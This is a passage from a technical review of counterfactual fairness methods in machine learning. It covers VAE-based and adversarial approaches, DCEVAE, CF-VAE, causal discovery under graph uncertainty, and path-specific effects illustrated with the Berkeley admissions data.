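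They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who had the outcome than for a random patient who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They measured unfairness by the average fairness penalty, before weighting. The table shows the results for race.

| Predictor | Long stay: AUC | Long stay: unfairness | Death: AUC | Death: unfairness |
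|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network using X and A | 0.851 | not reported | 0.893 | not reported |
| U and A, no fairness penalty | 0.843 | 0.0237 | 0.859 | 0.0929 |
| U and A, strongest penalty | 0.843 | 0.000024 | 0.800 | 0.0000012 |

For long stays, the fairness penalty cut unfairness by a factor of about 1,000 without lowering the AUC. The small loss of accuracy came from replacing the record with U. For deaths, switching to U lowered the AUC by 0.034, and the penalty lowered it by another 0.059.

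Without the penalty, the predictor was biased against Black patients under the new criterion. Changing a Black patient's race to any other lowered the predicted risk of a long stay on average, even when the outcome stayed the same, and changing another patient's race to Black raised it.

The loss of accuracy in predicting deaths may have to do with the patients whose race is recorded as unknown. There are 3,593 of them, and 7.2% died, three times the overall rate. Perhaps staff could not ask the sickest patients their race. The model treats "unknown" as a group like any other and forces its distribution of U to match everyone else's, so it has to represent these patients' worse health as an effect of A. The fairness penalty then stops the predictor from using that effect.

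The strongest penalty can also be stronger than necessary. With sex as the attribute, the second-strongest setting reduced unfairness in predicting deaths from 0.036 to 0.0000034, with an AUC of 0.872. The strongest setting reduced the AUC to 0.760.

All these unfairness figures depend on counterfactuals from the same VAE that supplied the training data. Pfohl and colleagues say that fairness measured this way is well defined only relative to the learned model. That model can fit the observed data and still differ arbitrarily from the process that produced them, so a predictor that passes their test may be unfair in reality. They do not guarantee that their VAE finds the right counterfactuals.

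### Why independence is neither necessary nor sufficient

Kusner and colleagues had argued that the penalty in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* was neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness. They describe it as making the distribution of U similar for people with the same X in different groups. That would be a mistake in the red-car example, where a driver with X = 3 has U = 1 in one group and U = 3 in the other. The actual penalty, like that of Pfohl and colleagues, only matches the groups' overall distributions of U, but the objection still holds.

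We saw earlier that independence is not sufficient, because the code for caution can have its sign reversed in one group and still be independent of the attribute. This kind of mismatch can also pass the fairness test of Pfohl and colleagues. Suppose a VAE stores two independent traits, frailty and anxiety, with frailty first for men and anxiety first for women. Its decoder receives the patient's sex, so it can decode both orders. Both traits have a standard normal distribution in each group, so the penalty is zero.

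A man with frailty 2 and anxiety −1 has the code (2, −1). The VAE generates his counterfactual by decoding the same code as a woman's, which gives someone with frailty −1 and anxiety 2. The same person as a woman would still have had frailty 2 and anxiety −1, so her code would have been (−1, 2). A predictor that uses the first number as the risk would therefore return 2 for him and −1 for her, but it seems fair on the VAE's counterfactual because it returns 2 there too.

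Independence is also not necessary for counterfactual fairness. Suppose the patients in one ethnic group are ten years younger on average than the other patients. Changing someone's ethnic group would not change their year of birth, so by Kusner and colleagues' lemma a prediction based only on year of birth is counterfactually fair. Its average still differs between the groups, so an independence penalty would rule it out. The hospital model includes age in X when race is the attribute. Because U has to be independent of race, the model must treat any age difference between racial groups as caused by race. Kim and colleagues therefore object that the penalty also removes information that is merely correlated with A.

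Kusner and colleagues add that a correct causal model needs no such correction. If U is independent of A and the encoder is exact, the codes in each group follow the prior. If they don't, either the encoder is inaccurate or U and A are dependent, and the penalty does not distinguish between the two. Kusner and colleagues do accept penalties on dependence when fitting the causal model, if explicit assumptions about the structural equations justify them. Pfohl and colleagues use their penalty when fitting the model, so it is a reasonable remedy for an inaccurate encoder, as long as nobody takes a low penalty as evidence that the predictions are fair.

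Such penalties can also miss dependence on the attribute that affects the predictor. The Fair VAE in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* uses a maximum mean discrepancy penalty, then takes the mean of each person's inferred distribution as their U. These means lie closer together in a group with less informative records, as with the averaged estimates of latent knowledge, even when codes sampled from the full distributions match across groups.

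### An adversary in place of the group penalty

*Adversarial learning for counterfactual fairness* (Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki, 2022; first posted in 2020) keeps the causal graph of Pfohl and colleagues but enforces the independence of U and A with an adversary, another network that learns to predict A from U. The encoder and decoder learn to reconstruct X and Y while making the adversary's predictions as poor as possible. Training alternates between the adversary and the encoder and decoder. If no network can predict A from U better than by guessing, U is independent of A.

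An adversary can handle a continuous attribute such as age, whereas the group penalty would need a separate sample of people at every age. Dividing ages into bins doesn't solve this, because bins wide enough to contain enough people for a reliable estimate also group people of quite different ages.

Grari and colleagues compared the methods on the Adult census dataset, with sex as the attribute. They measured the remaining dependence between U and A by the maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation between any function of U and any function of A. It ranges from 0, for independence, to 1. They also varied the encoder's inputs.

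| Method | Encoder uses X, Y and A | Encoder uses X and Y | Encoder uses X and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No independence constraint | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Each group matched to the prior | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Groups matched to each other | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Adversary | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The adversary did best in the first two arrangements. Matching each group to the prior did best when the encoder used X and A, as Pfohl and colleagues describe. On the three other datasets with a binary attribute, the adversary beat matching in this arrangement too, though only barely on one. None of the methods made U independent of A. *Counterfactual Fairness for Predictions using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) criticises VAE methods in general for this and for low accuracy.

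The lowest dependence, 0.18, came from an encoder that doesn't receive A, although Pearl's abduction step infers U from all the evidence. Such an encoder gives two people with the same X and Y the same distribution of U, whatever their groups. This is correct if X and Y alone determine U, as they do in the university example, where Y − X = 2U. Otherwise, the person's group is also evidence about U. The encoder can use Y because Grari and colleagues need U only to generate counterfactuals for training, and their final predictor takes X and A.

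They train this predictor with a penalty on the difference between its actual and counterfactual predictions, whether or not the outcome would have changed. On Adult, this reduced accuracy from 84.2% to 83.7% and unfairness from 0.0114 to 0.0002. The loss of accuracy was smaller on the recidivism and bank marketing data. However, the counterfactuals in this test came from their own adversarial model, which favours their method over the others.

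A simulation provides a better comparison because the true counterfactuals are known. Grari and colleagues invented a car insurer whose customers have five hidden traits, such as aggressiveness and inattention, and used age as the sensitive attribute. In the version with a binary attribute and outcome, an ordinary predictor was 99.5% accurate and had a true unfairness of about 0.18.

| Source of the counterfactuals used in training | Accuracy | True unfairness |
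|---|---|---|
| VAE without an independence constraint | 95.9% | 0.133 |
| VAE with a discrepancy penalty | 99.3% | 0.156 |
| VAE with an adversary | 93.2% | 0.0014 |

The adversary removed nearly all the unfairness but lowered accuracy by six percentage points. The discrepancy penalty left more unfairness than using no independence constraint. This is good evidence that an adversary can enforce independence better than the penalty can, but the simulation draws U independently of A, so it does not test whether independence is the right assumption.

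Even when that assumption holds, a model's own counterfactuals can be misleading. In the version with continuous age and cost, the best adversarial method reduced unfairness by 99.5% (from 0.249 to 0.0013) when measured with its own counterfactuals, but by 82% (from 1.12 to 0.20) when measured with the true ones.

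## Census incomes: separating what the attribute causes from what merely correlates with it

The hospital model's latent variable had to be independent of the sensitive attribute, so the model treated even an age difference between groups as an effect of that attribute. Kim and colleagues designed the Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder (DCEVAE) to separate what the attribute causes from what merely correlates with it. They give the example of a woman who went to a women-only school. If she had been a man, she would have gone to a different school but been born in the same year.

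### Too little change, and too much

A small example shows what can go wrong without this separation. Let A be 1 for men and 0 for women. Sex affects working hours D, which equal 2A + U<sub>d</sub>. Age R, in arbitrary units, averages 1 for the men and 0 for the women in the sample, but sex doesn't affect it. Income is Y = D + R. A woman with U<sub>d</sub> = 1 and R = 1 has D = 1 and Y = 2. As a man, she would have had D = 3 and the same age, so her income would have been 4.

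Kim and colleagues argue that CEVAE changes too little. Its latent variable can store working hours, including the part that sex caused. Switching the woman's sex, A, then leaves her hours at 1 and, in the extreme case, her income at 2. CEVAE also trains a separate output network for each sex, so a woman's counterfactual is computed by feeding her latent code into a network trained only on men's data.

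In mCEVAE, the penalty gives the codes the same distribution for both sexes, so a code can only record how old the woman is compared with other women. She is 1 above their average. Decoded as a man, she is 1 above the men's average, so her age becomes 2 and her income 5, which is too large a change.

### Two latent variables

DCEVAE avoids both errors by treating hours and age differently.

1. The analyst sorts the features into those that A affects, X<sub>d</sub>, and the rest, X<sub>r</sub>.
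2. One encoder infers a latent variable U<sub>d</sub> from A, X<sub>d</sub> and Y. Another infers U<sub>r</sub> from A, X<sub>r</sub> and Y.
3. The decoder reconstructs X<sub>d</sub> from A and U<sub>d</sub>, X<sub>r</sub> from U<sub>r</sub> alone, and Y from A and both latent variables.
4. Training makes U<sub>d</sub> independent of A and U<sub>r</sub>, but lets U<sub>r</sub> and A remain correlated.
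5. To generate a counterfactual, the model keeps both latent variables, switches A and recomputes X<sub>d</sub> and Y. X<sub>r</sub> keeps its recorded value.

The decoder corresponds to the factorisation

$$p(x_d,x_r,y,u_d,u_r\mid a)=p(u_d)\,p(u_r)\,p(x_d\mid a,u_d)\,p(x_r\mid u_r)\,p(y\mid a,u_d,u_r)$$

Both priors are standard normal distributions.

A discriminator enforces the independence in step 4. It is trained to distinguish real people's triples (a, u<sub>r</sub>, u<sub>d</sub>) from triples in which u<sub>d</sub> comes from a different, randomly chosen person. If it can do no better than chance, U<sub>d</sub> carries no information about A and U<sub>r</sub>. The shuffling keeps each person's a and u<sub>r</sub> together, so a correlation between age and sex doesn't help the discriminator, and training doesn't push the model to remove it. The adversary of Grari and colleagues, by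 contrast, penalizes any dependence between the latent variable and A.

To make the generated outcomes fair, Kim and colleagues add a term to the training loss:

$$\beta_f\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert p(y\mid a,u_d,u_r)-p(y\mid a',u_d,u_r)\rVert_2\,\big]$$

The expectation averages over everyone in the data and their inferred latent variables, and β<sub>f</sub> sets the strength of the term. The term is zero when switching A changes nobody's predicted outcome.

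The factorisation assumes more than the verbal description suggests. It gives U<sub>r</sub> the same prior for both sexes, so a model that followed it exactly would make age independent of sex. Age and sex can remain correlated only because the encoder may depart from the prior. The factorisation also makes X<sub>d</sub> and X<sub>r</sub> independent among people of the same sex, which would mean older women are no more likely to be widows than younger ones.

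Kim and colleagues give a proof that a model that recovers the joint distribution of all these variables also recovers the counterfactual effect, but one step replaces an intervention on A with an observation of A. This replacement is not valid in general if U<sub>r</sub> and A are correlated, the case DCEVAE was designed for.

### The effect of sex on income

Kim and colleagues tested the model on the Adult census data, with sex as A and an income above $50,000 as Y. They put race, age and native country in X<sub>r</sub> and the other features in X<sub>d</sub>. Without the fairness term, they estimated the total effect of sex, which is the share of people who would have a high income if everyone were male minus the share if everyone were female. They also estimated it within four subgroups defined by race and native country. They then trained a logistic regression and a support vector machine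 on data generated by each model and tested them on real records.

The comparison includes a conditional VAE, which is an ordinary VAE that also receives A, and CausalGAN, a generator that needs the complete causal graph.

| Source of data | Total effect | Error in the four subgroups | Accuracy, logistic regression | Accuracy, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.194 | – | 81.58% | 81.09% |
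| DCEVAE | 0.183 | 0.092 | 80.95% | 79.95% |
| mCEVAE | 0.148 | 0.179 | 78.77% | 78.84% |
| CEVAE | 0.095 | 0.340 | 79.09% | 76.15% |
| Conditional VAE | 0.151 | 0.152 | 79.45% | 78.86% |
| CausalGAN | 0.196 | 0.137 | 78.05% | 81.26% |

DCEVAE comes closest to the total effect among the VAEs and has the smallest subgroup error of all the methods. The subgroup errors appear to be sums over the four groups, although the paper defines them as averages. But mCEVAE's average estimate is closer to the target than DCEVAE's in two of the four subgroups. Across all four, the errors of mCEVAE's average estimates add up to 0.112, and the rest of its total subgroup error of 0.179 probably comes from variation between training runs.

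The "true" effect of 0.194 rests on an assumed graph, because nobody observed what these people would have earned as the other sex. If nothing causes sex or confounds its relationship with income, the total effect is the gap between men and women in the data. In Adult, about 30% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, a gap of between 19 and 20 percentage points. A model can therefore do well on this test by reproducing that gap, even if its counterfactuals for individuals are wrong. The assumption is also doubtful, since Fawkes and colleagues found that the usual causal assumptions fail for sex in Adult.

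The result for CEVAE fits Kim and colleagues' diagnosis, because switching A changes too little, but the result for mCEVAE does not. A model that treats every difference between the sexes as an effect of sex should estimate an effect equal to the whole gap, about 0.19, which would be too large if part of the gap is due to age. mCEVAE estimated 0.148, about the same as the conditional VAE, which has no independence penalty. mCEVAE's error must have another cause, perhaps imperfect training, so this experiment is weak evidence that DCEVAE does better because it keeps correlates of A.

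Kim and colleagues compared DCEVAE, trained with the fairness term, with CFGAN, the model from *Achieving Causal Fairness through Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), which generates fair data from a complete causal graph. CFGAN's data produced the most accurate classifiers and left little effect of sex, and DCEVAE's results were comparable. When CFGAN was given an incomplete graph, the classifiers were less accurate and more of the effect remained. This is a reason to prefer DCEVAE when an analyst can separate the features that sex affects from those that only correlate with it, but doesn't know the full causal graph.

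The fairness term applies to the decoder, though, and the decoder doesn't make the final predictions. Kim and colleagues train a classifier on the generated features and outcomes, including the counterfactual ones, and then apply it to people's raw features and recorded sex. In the red-car example, a regression on X and A learned a term, −6A, that cancelled the effect of race on X. A classifier trained on fair data may learn a similar correction for hours or occupation, but nothing guarantees that the correction is exact. The classifier never receives U<sub>d</sub>, and its loss doesn't penalise unfairness.

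### Mustaches

The distinction between causing and correlating is easier to see in pictures. Kim and colleagues trained the models on photographs of celebrities, with the presence of a mustache as A, and used them to generate the same face with only that attribute switched. Mustaches are far more common on men, but adding one does not make a woman male. DCEVAE produced women with mustaches, whereas the conditional VAE turned the women into men. CEVAE's images were blurry because the network that generates mustached faces was trained on hardly any women. A face-matching program recognised the original person in 33% of DCEVAE's images and 26% of the conditional VAE's. The mustaches were less convincing. A classifier detected the intended change in only about half of DCEVAE's images, and the other models did no better. Kim and colleagues also report that DCEVAE had the best realism score among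 the VAEs, but mCEVAE's was slightly better (175.3 against 176.6, where lower is better).

### What a fair prediction may keep

Keeping correlates of A is consistent with counterfactual fairness. In the example of hours and age, the fair prediction is U<sub>d</sub> + R + 1, where the 1 replaces the effect of sex with its average. The woman's prediction is 3, and it would still be 3 if she were a man. But men's predictions are still 1 higher than women's on average, because the men in the sample are older. The original gap was 3, so removing the effect of sex closes two-thirds of it. A method that measured age relative to each sex would close all of it, but would give different predictions to a man and a woman with the same age and the same U<sub>d</sub>.

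Whether the remaining gap is acceptable depends on why A and the other features are correlated. In Adult, sex and age may be correlated through selection, because the data cover only people who work and both can affect the decision to work. The choice of whether to accept the gap matters more when the attribute and the outcome share a cause, such as family circumstances.

The result also depends on the sorting in step 1, which the analyst does. If the analyst mistakenly puts hours in X<sub>r</sub>, the counterfactual leaves the woman's hours unchanged and her income at 2, which is CEVAE's error. If the analyst puts age in X<sub>d</sub>, the model has to attribute the age difference to sex and returns an income of 5, which is mCEVAE's error. DCEVAE can thus reproduce either mistake it was meant to correct, without necessarily fitting the data worse.

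### Building causal relations into the representation

*Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes another approach, the Counterfactual Fairness VAE (CF-VAE), which works with broader concepts instead of sorting individual features. An expert draws a small graph of concepts, such as intelligence → career, and each latent variable stands for one concept. The method never uses the outcome, so the same representation can serve several predictions.

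CF-VAE first infers latent variables U from the non-sensitive features and pushes them to be independent of each other. It then mixes them according to the expert's graph:

$$U'=(I-C^{\top})^{-1}U$$

Here I is the identity matrix and each entry of C is the strength of an arrow between two concepts. If the only arrow runs from the first concept to the second and has strength 1, then U′<sub>1</sub> = U<sub>1</sub> and U′<sub>2</sub> = U<sub>1</sub> + U<sub>2</sub>. A separate encoder turns A into its own code, and a penalty pushes each person's two codes towards being perpendicular. The predictor receives only U′.

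Xu and colleagues argue that U′ is not a descendant of A, because in their graph it causes the features. Silva criticised this step in another context, since calling a computed quantity a background variable does not make it one. The encoder computes the codes from X alone, so red-car drivers with the same X would get the same code even if they came from different groups and differed in aggression.

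The penalty doesn't solve this. Suppose everyone in one group has the codes (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for the other features, while the other group has (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Each person's codes are perpendicular, but the second code reveals the group.

On the law school data, a linear regression on CF-VAE's codes had an error of 0.931, compared with 0.932 for *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* and 0.865 for a regression on all the features, including race and sex. When Xu and colleagues switched the sensitive attributes, the root-mean-square change in the predictions was 0.013, 0.035 and 0.660 respectively. On Adult, logistic regression on the codes was 80.1% accurate, and switching the attributes changed 3.1% of decisions. With all the features, accuracy was 80.2% and 6.8% of decisions changed.

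The paper's fairness test switches A but leaves the features that A affects as recorded. This is the same mistake the auditor made in the red car example by changing only the entry for race. A predictor that ignored A would get a perfect score of zero on this test, even if it relied heavily on occupation or working hours. According to the paper's formulas, CF-VAE's codes for X don't depend on the recorded A either, so its scores should also be zero, apart from variation due to random sampling.

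The results are also weak evidence about the effect of causal constraints. In the law school experiment, the two concepts have no arrow between them, so C is zero and U′ equals U. The Adult experiment has three concepts with arrows between them, but the mixing matrix is fixed and invertible, so a linear model can make the same predictions from U′ as from U, and any benefit must come from how the constraints affect training. In a test on synthetic data, adding the constraints reduced the error of linear regression from 0.125 to 0.109, but Xu and colleagues added the pressure for independent concepts at the same time, which could explain the improvement.

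In CF-VAE, Xu and colleagues also treat Adult's features differently, counting race, age, sex and native country all as sensitive. An insurer or employer who agrees has no use for DCEVAE's second latent variable in these data, because the decision should not depend on any of the features that variable would preserve.

### When nobody knows which features the attribute affects

DCEVAE and CF-VAE both rely on someone supplying causal knowledge. Causal discovery algorithms try to obtain some of it from data by testing which variables are independent given others. This usually narrows the possibilities to a set of graphs. For example, A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply that A and C are independent given B, so the data can't distinguish them, even though C is a descendant of A only in the first graph.

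In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) sort features by whether A affects them in the remaining graphs. A feature is a definite descendant of A if A affects it in all of them, a definite non-descendant if A affects it in none, and a possible descendant otherwise. Kusner and colleagues' lemma implies that a prediction using only definite non-descendants is counterfactually fair whichever graph is correct.

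If nothing in the graph causes A, every feature can be classified as either a descendant or a non-descendant of A, with no "possible descendants" left over. Suppose A → B, and B is linked to C but A is not. If the arrow ran from C to B, then A and C would become dependent once B is known, as A and U did in the graph A → X ← U. The discovery algorithm can detect this pattern, so if it is absent, the arrow must run from B to C, and C is a descendant of A. Repeating this argument classifies the remaining features.

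Zuo and colleagues tried this on 395 school students, with sex as A and the average mathematics grade as the outcome. According to the algorithm, sex affected four features: study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. Predicting from only the non-descendants gave an error of 3.51, against 3.49 for a model with all the features. The increase can be much larger. On simulated data from random graphs with ten variables, using only definite non-descendants raised the average error from 0.62 to 1.14. Adding the possible descendants lowered it to 1.03 and left about 8% of the full model's unfairness.

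This guarantee does not cover the situation for which Kim and colleagues designed DCEVAE. Zuo and colleagues assume that there are no hidden confounders and no selection bias. If we also assume that nothing causes A (here, sex), then A is independent of everything it does not affect, so no feature can correlate with sex without being affected by it. Finding such a feature is evidence that at least one of these assumptions is false and that the guarantee therefore does not apply.

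Su, Tan and colleagues argue in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (2026) that discarding every descendant of A wastes information. They keep the features and calculate how unfair the predictor could be. When A may affect some of a person's known features, the counterfactual prediction usually has no single value, so they derive an upper and a lower bound by considering each combination of uncertain features that could be descendants. Three uncertain features give eight cases. The method needs only the part of the graph around A to find these cases, and it then adjusts the predictor to reduce the worst violation.

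*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) reduces the uncertainty by grouping features into clusters and learning only the arrows between clusters, which requires far fewer independence tests. The method finds several sets of clusters that might correct for confounding, at least one of which is valid, and penalises the largest unfairness measured with any of them. The results on the Adult dataset, with sex and race as sensitive attributes, also show the drawback of excluding descendants.

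| Predictor | AUC | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.874 | 0.030 |
| All features except A | 0.805 | 0.018 |
| Without clusters that are definitely descendants | 0.815 | 0.026 |
| Chikahara's method | 0.829 | 0.014 |
| Only non-descendants, from an assumed graph | 0.709 | 0 |

Chikahara's method keeps much of the accuracy that the last predictor loses, but its fairness gain over leaving out A is small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.010 and 0.014). Its criterion is also weaker than counterfactual fairness because it compares predictions across the whole population, so unfairness to some individuals can cancel out the opposite unfairness to others.

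Uncertainty about the graph also affects audits of existing models. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) resample the data many times and run a causal discovery algorithm on each sample. They generate counterfactuals from each resulting graph and count how many decisions change. The spread of these counts across graphs gives a confidence interval for the audit.

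They applied this to the Adult dataset with three classifiers that did not receive sex as an input. With no prior knowledge, the audit found no discrimination by sex, but with high uncertainty. When they required sex, race, age and native country to come before all other features, with no links among the four, the audit found discrimination against women with high confidence. Assuming no link between sex and age again leaves DCEVAE nothing to separate.

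An interval can be narrow even when the assumptions behind it are wrong. In a simulation with two features, Valério and colleagues calculated the share of people rejected by a logistic regression who would be accepted if A changed from 0 to 1. With no prior knowledge, the average was 20.5% (interval 0 to 60%). Requiring A to come first gave 57.9% (50% to 66.7%), and forbidding an arrow from A to the first feature gave 0.4% (0 to 6.7%). These last two intervals do not overlap, although both audits used the same data and classifier.

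## University admissions: basing a decision on a mediator

Counterfactual fairness removes a sensitive attribute's whole effect on a prediction, including any part that people might accept as fair. The usual example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, where women applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants. The statistical software R includes the counts for the six largest departments.

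| Department | Men who applied | Share of men admitted | Women who applied | Share of women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| 2 | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| 3 | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| 4 | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| 5 | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| 6 | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.4% |

Within departments, admission rates for men and women are mostly similar, and the largest gap, in department 1, favours women. The overall rates look like discrimination against women because just over half of the men, but only 7% of the women, applied to departments 1 and 2, which admitted almost two-thirds of their applicants. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) uses the same 4,526 applications but gives the overall rate for men as 45.5%, which does not match the counts.

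Sex (A) affects department choice (M), which affects admission (Y), so department choice is a mediator between sex and admission. In their supplement, Kusner and colleagues use the word "confounder" when explaining why a university may use department choice. Department choice cannot be a confounder because it has only one effect in the graph. The word fits only sex, which confounds the relationship between department choice and admission if there is also a direct arrow from A to Y.

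### Keeping or removing the effect on department choice

Suppose a model predicts each applicant's chance of admission from the overall admission rate in the chosen department. The predictions average 45.1% for men and 29.5% for women. The gap remains because the predictions depend on the department, and sex affects where people apply. The predictions also retain information about each application, such as the fact that department 4 admits only 34% of its applicants.

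Full counterfactual fairness compares a woman's prediction with the one she would have received as a man, and as a man she might have applied to a different department. We don't know which one, so we assume that everyone would keep their rank if their sex changed (Silva's ρ = 1), where each sex is ranked by department, from the highest admission rate to the lowest. The woman in the middle of the women's ranking applied to department 4, and the man in the middle of the men's ranking applied to department 2, so as a man she would have applied to department 2. Zhou and colleagues' method averages the admission rates of the two departments, weighted by the shares of women and men, which gives her a prediction of 51%. Under the same assumption, a man who applied to department 4 would have applied to department 5 as a woman, and his prediction is 30%.

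These predictions are poor forecasts, because both people applied to a department that admits 34% of applicants. If department 4 based its decisions on them, it would favour the woman over an equally qualified man. Someone who thinks that schools steered girls away from certain subjects may want this correction. Kusner and colleagues judge that the university doesn't need to make it if the applicant controlled the choice of department.

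### Resolving variables and proxies

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) lets the analyst decide which variables are resolving, meaning that the protected attribute A influences them in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if a chain of arrows leads from A to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. If department choice is resolving, the university may use it, but may not treat men and women who apply to the same department differently.

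A proxy is a descendant of A that should not influence the decision, such as an applicant's name. The "benevolent viewpoint" allows every path from A unless it passes through a proxy, whereas the "skeptic viewpoint" forbids every path unless a resolving variable blocks it. If nobody has labelled an applicant's hobbies as a proxy or a resolving variable, only the benevolent viewpoint lets them influence the decision.

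Data cannot replace these judgements. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the data can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination. Their proof uses two causal models that produce identical data. In one, A affects the outcome only through a resolving variable. In the other, A affects the outcome directly, and the best predictor combines A with a consequence of the outcome. The predictor makes the same predictions in both models but shows unresolved discrimination only in the second. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes labelling variables as a matter of "deliberate judgment calls".

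Once the analyst has chosen a proxy N, the prediction must have the same distribution whatever value one sets N to:

$$P(\hat{Y}\mid do(N=n))=P(\hat{Y}\mid do(N=n'))$$

Deleting N from the inputs is enough only if N affects no other input. Suppose N = A + noise and a feature X = A + N + noise, where A and the noise in N have equal variance. The university can use X − N, which N does not affect but A still does, as the benevolent viewpoint allows. Subtracting the part of X that N predicts would be a mistake. Because A confounds N and X, regressing X on N gives a slope of 1.5 instead of 1, so raising N by 1 lowers X − 1.5N by 0.5.

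Removing unresolved discrimination requires A as an input. If A affects both a resolving variable and some other feature, the predictor needs a term in A to cancel A's direct effect on that feature. Kilbertus and colleagues find no general way to remove the unresolved influence while keeping the resolved one if the predictor lacks this term. The insurer in the red-car example needed race as an input for a similar reason.

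### Constraining the effect along chosen paths

Judging each path as fair or unfair is more precise than labelling variables, because one variable can lie on both kinds of path. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) defines discrimination as an effect of A along paths that the analyst judges unfair. In its example of hiring for construction work, an applicant's sex should not affect the decision directly or through their number of children, but it may affect the decision through a test of physical strength. For an accounting job, the path through the strength test would be unfair too.

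The simplest case forbids only the direct path. Let Y(a, M(a′)) be the outcome if A were a but the mediator took the value it would have had under a′. The natural direct effect is

$$\mathrm{NDE}=\mathbb{E}[Y(a,M(a'))]-\mathbb{E}[Y(a')]$$

Nabi and Shpitser find the same idea in a 1996 ruling by an American court, which asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex and "everything else had been the same".

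If no hidden variable affects both department choice and admission, we can calculate the direct effect of sex on admission from the Berkeley counts. Suppose women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions as men, and each department had admitted women at its actual rate for women. The university would then have admitted 51.6% of the women, compared with 44.5% of the men, a direct effect of 7.1 percentage points in favour of women. The effect through department choice is −21.3 points, and the two effects add up to the overall gap of −14.2 points.

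The direct effect nearly disappears if one averages over the women's choices of department instead. With those choices and the men's admission rates, the university would have admitted 30.2% of the women, 0.1 percentage points below their actual rate. Most of the change comes from department 1, which received 31% of the men's applications but 6% of the women's. A university that wants a direct effect of zero therefore has to decide whose choices to average over.

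*Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) writes the effect along any set ρ of unfair paths as

$$\Delta^{\rho}=\mathbb{E}[Y(1,0;\rho)-Y(0)]$$

where Y(1, 0; ρ) is the outcome with A set to 1 along the paths in ρ and to 0 along all others. Nabi and Shpitser fit a model by maximum likelihood while keeping such an effect between two limits. The fitted model describes a hypothetical fair world as close as possible to the real one. (The formula they print for the construction example measures the effect through the strength test, the path they allow, so it is probably a slip.)

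New applicants come from the real world, and some of their features have a different distribution in the fair world. For these features, Nabi and Shpitser average over the values that are plausible under the fair model instead of using the applicant's own. This loses information about the individual.

A test of the approach used records of criminal defendants to predict who would reoffend. It allowed effects of race through prior convictions but not direct effects. In an unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Keeping this factor between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while leaving race out of the model lowered it to 64.0%.

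A direct effect includes any effect that does not pass through the recorded mediators. Nabi and Shpitser also estimated the direct effect of race on the risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use. They found an odds ratio of 2.1 and call the tool severely discriminatory. But COMPAS does not use race as an input, so any such effect must run through inputs missing from their data, perhaps family history or social status. Whether the effect is discriminatory depends on whether those paths are fair.

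### A definition for individuals

An average effect of zero can hide opposite effects on different people. Kusner and colleagues therefore adapt their individual definition. For Berkeley, with only the direct path ruled out, it requires

$$P\big(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a,\,M\leftarrow m}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a\big) = P\big(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a',\,M\leftarrow m}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a\big)$$

for every y and a′, where m is the department the person actually chose. A woman's prediction must stay the same if she becomes a man who applies to the same department.

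A predictor that uses only the department satisfies this. *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) notes that predicting without A removes the direct effect completely. But leaving sex out can bias what the model learns about each department, just as leaving out group biased the effect of education in the loan example. If every department discriminates against women, departments with more female applicants admit fewer people overall, so everyone who applies to them gets a lower score. Fitting the model with sex included and then averaging over sex corrects this, as it did for group in the loan example.

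Kusner and colleagues' definition holds fixed every feature that isn't on an unfair path. It can't separate fair from unfair influences when both affect the same feature, such as a strength test that depends on both sex and work experience. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa (2019) handles this by setting the protected attribute A separately for each arrow in the causal graph.

### Correcting only the unfair paths

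Suppose a construction firm predicts supervisors' ratings Y from sex A (1 for men, 0 for women), experience M and strength L. All values are relative to the average woman:

$$M=2A+U_M,\qquad L=A+M+U_L,\qquad Y=3A+M+2L$$

Men have two more years of experience because other firms refused to hire women, and supervisors add three points for men out of prejudice. The firm considers both effects unfair but accepts that men are one point stronger at the same level of experience. An applicant with A = 1, M = 3 and L = 5 has an ordinary prediction of 16.

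Chiappa's method works as follows, with "female" as the baseline.

1. Infer the background variables from the applicant's actual record: U<sub>M</sub> = 3 − 2 = 1 and U<sub>L</sub> = 5 − 1 − 3 = 1.
2. Recompute experience with sex set to female, which gives 1.
3. Recompute strength from the corrected experience, but with the applicant's actual sex, because this arrow is fair. The result is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.
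4. Predict the rating from the corrected features with sex set to female: 1 + 2 × 3 = 7.

In symbols, the fair prediction is the mean of

$$Y_{a'}\big(M_{a'},\,L_a(M_{a'})\big)$$

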